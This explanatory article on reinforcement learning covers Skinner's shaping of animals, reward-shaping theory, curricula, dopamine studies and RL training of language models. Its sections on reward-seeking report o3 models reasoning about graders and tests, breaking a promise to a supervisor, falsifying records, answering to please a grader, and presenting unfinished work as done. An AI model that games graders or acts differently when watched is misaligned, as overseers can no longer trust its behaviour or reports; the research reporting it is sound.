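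The two limits can differ. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains software agents, sets them at 0.2 below and 0.28 above, following a recipe called "clip-higher". The higher upper limit lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase slightly more. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28%, rather than 1.2%, before training stops pushing it up.

### Scoring eight answers against each other

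Policy gradient methods treat a language model as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer. In the early 2020s, developers mostly got this reward from reward models trained on human preferences, and used PPO with a critic to spread it over the tokens. The critic is often as large as the language model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it. Junxiao Song of the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed the method, according to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the group's average score becomes the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

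A = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The rarer result has the larger advantage, positive or negative, so each answer with that result has a larger effect on the model. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are right, each of them gets +0.38 and the wrong answer gets −2.65.

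Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including any false start that the model later corrected. This is a crude way to assign credit, and it relies on averaging over many answers to separate useful steps from useless ones. It also fails completely when all eight answers get the same score. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that eight wrong answers have a mean score of 0 and advantages of 0, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn.

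### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running unit tests. Developers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists proof checkers and simulator scores as sources of reward, and gives automatic checking as one reason this kind of training became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

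DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text. The team applied GRPO to this model without first giving it worked solutions to learn from. One rule rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The model learned to write long chains of reasoning that no one had demonstrated. The team did not use a neural network to judge the outputs because it had found that doing so may lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts.

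R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the team trained the full R1 in four stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes them. The team first trained the model on example solutions. It then ran GRPO with rule-based rewards, including one for sticking to a single language. Next, it trained the model on about 800,000 examples, which combined the model's best answers with other material. Finally, it ran GRPO again, adding learned rewards for helpfulness and safety to the rule-based ones.

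By 2026 developers were applying the same methods to agents that take many steps, such as editing files and running commands. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters and reports gains from larger-scale reinforcement learning on coding, which a program can check, and on web development, which is harder to check that way. Such training takes a lot of computing power. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, training on 64 high-end graphics processors took 160 hours for a model with 9 billion parameters and 240 hours for one with 27 billion.

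Long tasks also bring back the credit-assignment problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that sparse, hard-to-verify rewards cause such agents' training to collapse or stall. In some of these collapses, the agent could still use its tools, but it had started making formatting errors that hid this ability.

### New abilities or better odds?

To test whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, researchers usually give the model many tries at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance on each try therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. If training only makes the model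 more reliable, the trained model should score higher than the original at k = 1 and lose that lead as k grows.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries increased. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. During one training run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell.

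Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved on a school-level test. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of these 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The team also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but checked only two problems. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems the small model could solve.

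Later work has often found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries, and the trained model solved 19, including none of the 10 that the base model had failed to solve. The developers cancelled a longer run because of this result. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve but gained 5.4% that it couldn't, a small net loss.

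In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that such totals hide real learning. Once a model has solved a problem once in eight tries, its chance of solving it within 256 is almost 1, so more training on that problem can add almost nothing to pass@256. The extra training only concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and it may lose rarer ones that other problems require. In their experiments, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average first-try accuracy on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256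 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. They then built a method that gives such problems the most weight in training.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a much smaller model through 13 saved stages of training and saw no narrowing.

| Study and test | Training | First try | Within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MATH-500 | GRPO | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% |
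| Chen and colleagues, AIME 2025 | GRPO | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, AIME 2025 | weighted to unsolved problems | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% |
| Bangera and Gupta, GSM8K | standard RLVR, first to last saved stage | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% |

Some of these differences amount to only a few problems. AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so the fall under GRPO is two problems and the rise in the next row is three. The rise that Bangera and Gupta report is also three problems, out of 128. A model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it. If its chance of success on each try were 1 in 500, it would fail all 256 tries about 60% of the time.

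Studies of the models' internal activity haven't settled the matter either. Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic errors in solutions and trained simple detectors to spot them from this activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage of training, so training hadn't made the errors easier to detect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly active by the end.

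A more direct approach is to transplant pieces of the trained model's behaviour. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write competition solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Training had raised first-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens recovered 90.5% of that gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Sampling more heavily from the answers to which the base model already gave high probability didn't help on these problems. So although the token replacements seem to support the view that the base model had the ability all along, they added something that its own probabilities did not supply.

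The two sides may also mean different things by "a new ability". Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will finish about once in 165 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it will finish in 60% of attempts. The model could already do each step, but it rarely completed all ten. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that training can produce new abilities, because training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build long solutions that the base model lacked.

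Experiments on combining skills partly support this view. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a small model trained on problems made of two linked parts reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40% for a model trained on ordinary problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had every separate skill also improved on longer chains, but only if it had seen some two-part examples before reinforcement learning began. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

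Cai and colleagues got past this limit by pausing GRPO in each of three rounds to show the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond what it could solve. On average across five models, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while training with the teacher's solutions raised it by 9.8. So, at least on small models and mathematics, standard recipes mostly make a model more likely to reach solutions it could already produce. They also produce some new solutions, and the balance depends heavily on which problems the model practises. These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so they don't show how far the largest systems of 2026 have gone beyond their base models.

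### Does the model want the reward?

Skinner's dog was hungry before the lesson started. It tasted the food, and would have eaten it even without touching the cupboard first. Nothing like this happens when a language model gets a reward of 1. After the model finishes its answer, a separate program computes a score, and the training software uses the score to change the model's weights slightly. The model doesn't receive the score as an input, so the reward affects its later answers only through the changed weights.

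In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued from this that people are wrong to assume a trained agent will pursue reward. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the act, such as spotting rubbish and grasping it. Turner sees no reason for the robot to later seize the button and press it over and over, since thoughts about the button played no part in the behaviour that earned the reward. A robot that cares about tidying would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might train the robot to care about something else.

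One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Similarly, a breeder could tell a hundred dogs to sit, breed from those that do, and end up with dogs that sit on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. (Unlike a breeder, who doesn't know which genes to change, a gradient also identifies which weights to change.) Turner accepts that selection happens but denies that it favours agents that want reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that care about doing so. If the only rewarded spot is also the only red one, training selects just as strongly for going to red things as for seeking reward.

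The argument has limits, some of which Turner stated. It covers methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without planning ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A program that searches possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward is clearly pursuing reward in some sense. Q-learning also guarantees a reward-maximising policy eventually, but only if the agent tries everything infinitely often, and Turner replies that no agent in the real world will do so.

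The argument is harder to make for language models. When training begins, Turner's robot has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has already learned about rewards, graders and tests from text, so it can reason about them from the start, and if that reasoning leads to a high score, training will strengthen it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case, and has since said he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. Training on many different tasks further encourages reward-seeking, because a habit of working out what the grader will score highly helps in all of them.

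### Evidence from models that reason about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report direct evidence of such reasoning in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They studied part of o3's training, before any safety training. In tests of whether the model would behave well, the share of cases in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on these tests. It also reasoned more about hidden checks and rewards in ordinary engineering tasks. Longer reasoning didn't explain the rise, because in at least one test the length stayed roughly constant. The behaviour was rare in real use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled coding conversations inside OpenAI.

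Whether a model mentions a grader doesn't reliably show whether the thought of the grader affects its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and watched for changes in behaviour. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader, they will write different code. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short coding tasks it identified the right party each time.

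They then used it on the o3 training run, with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed would score well. Neither version was the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

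That further training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% of cases in the late version to 2.7% in the released one, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model in the first test had stopped thinking about graders or had only stopped writing those thoughts down. Anthropic has found signs of unwritten thoughts about grading in Claude Opus 4.8. Højmark and colleagues cite its report that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

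An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), disputes how much of this carries over to everyday use. It distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from a flexible pursuit of reward. Some models keep presenting unfinished work as a success even after a user has made clear that this is unwelcome. The essay argues that a model trying to please its judge would stop, so the behaviour looks more like a reflex. One of the researchers behind the o3 studies replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The essay's author agreed that the experiments show this, but maintained that it depends on the context and explains little of what most users see.

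By Turner's own test, a model is a reward-seeker if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues describe an example from the o3 run that comes close to meeting this test. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such choices are. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to their weights.

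## What can a trainer do when the learner never stumbles on the rewarded behaviour?

Every method described so far requires the agent to earn a reward by accident before it can learn anything. In a long or difficult task, the agent may never earn one.

Researchers call a reward sparse when the agent earns something only for completing the task. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button or opening a window, with a reward of 1 for each step on which the object was where it should be and 0 otherwise. An arm that reached the goal by chance quickly learned the best policy. In many runs, the arm never reached the goal, and its score stayed at zero throughout training. Since every failure earns 0, an arm that almost presses the button earns no more than one that moves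 around on the other side of the table.

How long a learner takes to reach a reward by luck depends heavily on how far a mistake sets it back. The coin-tossing dog needs 20 moves on average to get home from tile 1, and in a row of n tiles the average is n(n + 1), so a yard of 20 tiles would take it 420 moves. That is slow but bearable, because a wrong step loses only a little ground. Suppose instead that a single wrong step ends the walk and the dog has to start again from tile 1. It must then choose correctly 20 times in a row to reach the door. The chance of this is (1/2)²⁰, so it will need about a million walks on average to get its first treat. With 30 tiles it will need about a billion. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a chain of this kind to illustrate sparse rewards in general, and compares it to Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game on which DQN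 did about as well as random play.

An ε-greedy rule doesn't help here, because all the Q-values are tied until the first treat and the agent moves at random anyway. Better exploration can help a great deal. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a similar problem of N steps in which random exploration takes on the order of 2^N attempts. An agent that assigns high values to untried actions, and so keeps heading for places it hasn't seen, learns the best policy within N attempts. A dog trainer can't change how a dog explores, but can change which behaviours earn a treat.

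### Agnes runs up the wall

In his 1951 article, Skinner also explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever it raises its head above the line, and chooses a higher line once the dog does this often. Joseph Roddy, a writer for the American magazine LOOK, doubted that it was so easy. In 1952 he brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up the wall.

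The test was riskier than Roddy may have realised. According to the psychologist Gail Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner had never trained a dog this way when he wrote the instructions. He had first shaped an animal by hand only in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball with its beak. In his earlier experiments, a machine had given the rats their food.

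Skinner used the photographer's flash as the marker, so the camera would record every step of the lesson. He first followed each flash with a small cube of beef, which also got Agnes used to the light. He had taped horizontal stripes to the wall. Whenever Agnes raised her head above the current stripe, he set off the flash and gave her meat, then moved on to a higher stripe. Within 20 minutes she was running up the wall. Skinner's student Charlie Ferster then taught her to open a kitchen wastebasket by stepping on its pedal.

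Skinner called this the method of successive approximations. It works because behaviour varies. Suppose the height of a dog's nose follows a bell curve with an average of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its nose will rise above 100 cm only about once in 3.5 million movements, which is too rare to wait for, but it will rise above 60 cm about one time in six. If rewarding those movements lifts the average to 60 cm, the dog will clear 70 cm about one time in six, so the trainer can move the line up to that height. If each step works the same way, the fifth line is at 100 cm, and the dog will clear it about one time in six.

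Peterson thinks Skinner was also lucky. Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up, and Peterson doubts that every breed could learn to run so high up a wall in 20 minutes. The stripes helped too. Skinner had put them there to guide his own eye, but the photographs suggest that Agnes was jumping at them. A modern trainer would deliberately teach the dog to touch a target and then move the target up the wall. Peterson guesses that this would have taken 5 or 10 minutes. The demonstration shows that shaping can be fast, but not how fast it usually is, because it used a single dog that was well suited to the task.

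### When extra rewards backfire

Programmers took over the word "shaping", but they usually mean something different by it. They add extra rewards to the original one and leave them in place throughout training. Suppose the yard dog's owner gets tired of waiting for it to find the door, and gives it a treat worth 1 for every step to the right, including the last one through the door. With γ at 0.9, going straight home from tile 1 earns

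1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44.

But the dog could also step right to tile 2, step back to tile 1, and go on doing this for ever. It would then earn 1 on every other move, for a return of

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The dog could do even better by walking to tile 4 and pacing there, which is worth 6.16. The owner wanted the dog to come home sooner, but these rewards encourage it to stay out.

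The pacing is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. Discounting limits the value of pacing, so a treat worth more than 4.74 at the door would bring the dog in. Cutting the reward for each of the other rightward steps to less than 0.21 would also work, but with γ at 0.99 that reward would have to be less than about 0.02. Without discounting, no treat at the door would be big enough, because the dog can always pace for longer.

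The best-known example comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, which is hard to discover by chance. So they rewarded it for driving towards the goal, but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned rewards on the half of each circle that took it closer to the goal, and wasn't punished on the other half. Later experiments found that people who give rewards themselves create such loops too.

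Extra rewards can change the best policy even when the agent can't loop for ever. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus on every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate this way, but it may still make a detour worthwhile.

### Taking the reward back on the return trip

The obvious repair is to charge the dog for each step to the left. Without discounting, a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 cancel, so pacing earns nothing. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the general rule, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains with a proof and examples. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. An agent that moves from s to s′ gets, on top of the ordinary reward,

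F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that every policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa.

To prove it, follow an agent that starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on. Its extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T moves, only the two ends are left:

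γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the walk never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0 along with γ^T, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. If the walk does end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0, which makes the term 0. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. This adds the same number to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, and a policy that is nearly the best stays nearly the best.

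In the yard, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the door. The extra rewards are then as follows.

| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 | Tile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Extra reward for moving right | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Extra reward for moving left | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

A dog that goes home from tile 3 collects extra rewards of 1.1 and then 1, which come to 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. A dog that paces between tiles 3 and 4 forever collects 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38 on each round trip, which adds up to 0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = 2. The extra rewards are equal, so going home is better only because it also earns the treat at the door, which is worth 0.9 from tile 3.

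A dog on tile 1 can still earn 0.4 by walking into the fence, which leaves it where it is. If it does this for ever, it collects 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4, the same amount it would have collected in extra rewards on the way home. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the theorem allows a loop to earn extra reward, but an agent can't raise its total by looping.

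The condition about the final state is easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer measures the distance to the dog's bowl, which is two steps beyond the door. The potential is then −3 at tile 4 and −2 at the doorway, where the walk ends. Going in from tile 4 earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 in extra reward and 1 for the treat, a total of 2.2. Pacing for ever earns 3, so the dog stays out.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards, potential-based rewards are the only extra rewards certain to be safe, apart from rescaling the original reward. Bahrpeyma warns that this does not rule out other extra rewards, which can be safe in a particular environment. In the yard, for example, a bonus of less than 0.21 for each step right was safe.

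Engineers also penalise lost progress without following the formula. In Freethink's *If you train robots like dogs, they learn faster*, Andrew Hundt of Johns Hopkins University describes a block-stacking robot whose training drew on his experience with dogs. The robot earned points for sub-tasks and lost points for undoing its own work, for example by knocking over the stack. Hundt said it reached 100% accuracy in two days, which used to take a month. Not all of the gain came from the points, because the team also added a check that stopped the robot from trying hopeless actions such as grasping at empty space.

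### Where a good potential comes from

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal potential would be the return that the best policy earns from each state. In the yard, that is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for tiles 1 to 4. Every correct move, including the one that earns the treat, would then score exactly 0 in total, and every wrong move would immediately score less than 0. For example, moving left from tile 2 would score −0.15. The dog could learn what to do on each tile without waiting for value to spread back from the door. But a designer who knew these numbers could work out the best policy from them and wouldn't need to train the dog.

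In practice, designers make an estimate. In one of the 1999 experiments, the agent crossed a grid, losing 1 point per move. Each move had an 80% chance of going the intended way and otherwise went in a random direction. Ng and colleagues guessed that the agent would make about 0.8 steps of progress per move, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent that gets potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with Φ(s) in its table instead of 0. The potential is in effect a first guess at the values, which experience then corrects. According to Bahrpeyma, the two agents also behave identically if they store their values in a table and choose actions by a rule such as ε-greedy, but this may not hold if they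 use a neural network.

A good guess is hard to make when the states are web pages or camera images. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that navigate websites, reports that exact potentials are rarely practical there. Many methods use rough measures of progress instead and give up the guarantee.

Müller and Kudenko kept the guarantee and used a vision-language model, a program that takes in both pictures and text, for the guessing. They showed it pairs of images of the robot arm, described the goal in words, and asked which image was closer to it. They then trained a network to predict these preferences and used its output as the potential. On the button task the model was right 59% of the time, not much better than chance, yet the arm still learned faster than it did with a reward people had designed for that task. On two other tasks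 the model did no better than chance, and the extra rewards helped only slightly.

When the researchers instead added the output of a network trained on such preferences to the reward, without taking differences, it hindered learning on three of five tasks. The network's mistakes had become part of the arm's reward. In a separate test of their own method, they gave the arm a potential built from labels that were all wrong, so it pointed away from the goal. The arm was slow at first but still learned the task.

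That experiment also shows the theorem's main gap, which is that it guarantees the best policy stays the same but doesn't limit how long the agent takes to find it. If the yard dog's potential were highest at the fence, going home would still be the best policy, but the shaping rewards would encourage a dog that had never found the treat to stay around tile 1. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explained the benefit of shaping in terms of the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives information about it. Shaping speeds up learning when it shortens this horizon, as it does in the yard, from four moves to one.

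The theory also leaves out some things that matter when a neural network replaces the table. Adding a constant to every potential should not change which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 study by Müller and Kudenko in which doing so measurably changed how well shaping worked.

The potential can change during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds as long as each extra reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. This allows the agent to improve the potential as it learns. Bahrpeyma reviews a 2025 method that uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential. With experience replay, the terms no longer cancel if the program updates only the second half of a stored reward. Müller and Kudenko avoided this by recalculating all the stored rewards whenever they retrained the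 potential, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing.

### Moving the goal instead

Skinner, by contrast, rewarded Agnes for small jumps at the start of the lesson and took nothing back when she came down, which was risky by the standards of the theorem. If he had kept rewarding her for reaching the lowest stripe, she could have spent all afternoon collecting rewards for jumping no higher. He avoided this by withdrawing each reward as soon as she no longer needed it. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes how to teach a dog to fetch slippers in the same way. At first the dog gets a treat for going into the closet on hearing "slippers", later only if it also goes near the slippers, and then only if it picks them up.

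Potential-based shaping keeps the task the same and adds extra rewards that can stay permanently. An animal trainer instead sets a series of tasks, each with its own reward, and only the last task has to match what the trainer wants. Machine-learning researchers call this a curriculum.

A curriculum can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs to reach a reward. In the yard of 20 tiles where one wrong step ends the walk, the trainer could start the dog on tile 20, where it has an even chance of going through the door and will need two walks on average. Once it does this reliably, the trainer starts it on tile 19. The dog has only one new choice to get right, so it will again need about two walks. Over all 20 tiles that makes about 40 walks, plus the practice needed to make each step reliable, compared with about a million if the dog always started on tile 1.

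By the 1990s, roboticists were copying animal trainers' use of successive approximation. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) modelled it as a way of editing a robot's built-in behaviours, and a mobile robot learned several tasks this way.

Developers of language models have recently run into the same problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) deals with programming puzzles that a model never solves, however many times it tries. The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests its programs passed. Some attempts now scored better than others, but progress soon levelled off, with fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely solved. They then rewarded only complete solutions, much as Skinner stopped rewarding the lower stripes.

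Partial credit is harder to give when nobody knows which steps are good. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a map with ten branches, each ten points long, running out from a centre. The model had to write down the path from the centre to a named tip, and it never succeeded. Two of the four training methods they tried reward single steps of reasoning. To score a step, these methods have a model finish the answer from that point several times and check whether its chance of success has gone up. But when every attempt fails, every step scores 0, so the dense reward gave no more information than the sparse one. The researchers then used more capable models to finish the answers. About half of the steps now got a score other than 0, but the small model still didn't learn, and it often ended up repeating the same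 characters or words.

Mixing in an equal number of easier maps, with five branches of five points, worked without any change to the training method. The model learned these and then the harder ones. But when it trained with two other kinds of easier map, it mastered those and still failed the hard ones. With two branches of five points, it learned to check two branches and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. With five branches of two points, it could look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to turn back from a wrong branch.

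Some researchers now let a program choose the next task. *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS* (2025) describes an automated mouse cage whose program fits a simple statistical model to each animal's past choices, predicts how each possible trial would change its later ones, and picks the trial that should bring the mouse closest to the behaviour the researchers want. In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025) simulated a teacher that is given only its student's record of successes and failures. In an earlier version of this work, Tong, Iyer and colleagues (2023) found that the best teachers go back and forth between easier and harder tasks, much as Skinner advised for the cupboard lesson, instead of only raising the difficulty step by step. They do this because a student that fails too often stops getting rewards and starts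 to lose what it has already learned.

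## Do dogs and other animals learn the way the algorithms do?

Many different learning rules would make a rewarded action more common, so the fact that shaping works on both dogs and programs doesn't show that they learn the same way. A stricter test is to look for the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the learner predicted and what it got, in an animal's brain. Another is to check whether animals learn at the speed the algorithms predict.

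### Dopamine and the prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which send signals to brain regions involved in motivation. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of these neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. Several days later, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

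The temporal-difference error follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and future rewards aren't discounted. Before training, the monkey predicts 0 and gets 1, so the error is +1 at the juice. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error is +1 at the light. If the juice then comes, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and if it doesn't, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

Experiments on rats also suggest that animals learn from errors in prediction. A rat first learns that a light means food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows, but the rat learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. The light already predicts the food, so the error is 0 and the sound gains no value. If animals simply connected food with whatever came before it, the sound would gain value too.

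A matching pattern doesn't prove that the brain does this calculation. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that might do it. They first taught mice that a smell came before an artificial burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives many of the dopamine neurons' signals. Cells there called D1 neurons gradually came to respond to the smell, much as an estimate of its value would. They then took untrained mice and stimulated their D1 neurons directly in seven patterns. If dopamine reports the error, it should depend mainly on changes in D1 activity. As predicted, dopamine rose when the stimulation started and dipped when it stopped.

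During steady stimulation, dopamine settled below its normal level, which the formula also predicts. If the value stays at V and no reward comes, the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1. The team estimated from these responses that γ in this circuit is 0.53 per second. Earlier estimates from mice were 0.56 in one study but about 0.9 in another.

The mice's learned dopamine responses to the smell were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water, so the team also tested real rewards. When they silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug, dopamine neurons responded much more strongly to water that a smell had predicted, but no more strongly to unexpected water. This fits the idea that the region supplies part of the prediction that the brain subtracts from the reward.

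### The time between rewards

The update also depends on the learning rate, α, which sets how far each error moves the estimate. In Q-learning the designer picks α, and it does not depend on elapsed time, so ten walks home teach the yard dog exactly the same whether they take ten minutes or ten hours.

Mice don't learn like this, according to *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). Thirsty mice heard a short tone and got a drop of sugar water about a second later. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day. Another waited 600 seconds and had six. The researchers worked out how many trials each mouse needed before it began licking when it heard the tone, before the water arrived. They then tried other intervals between trials.

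| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
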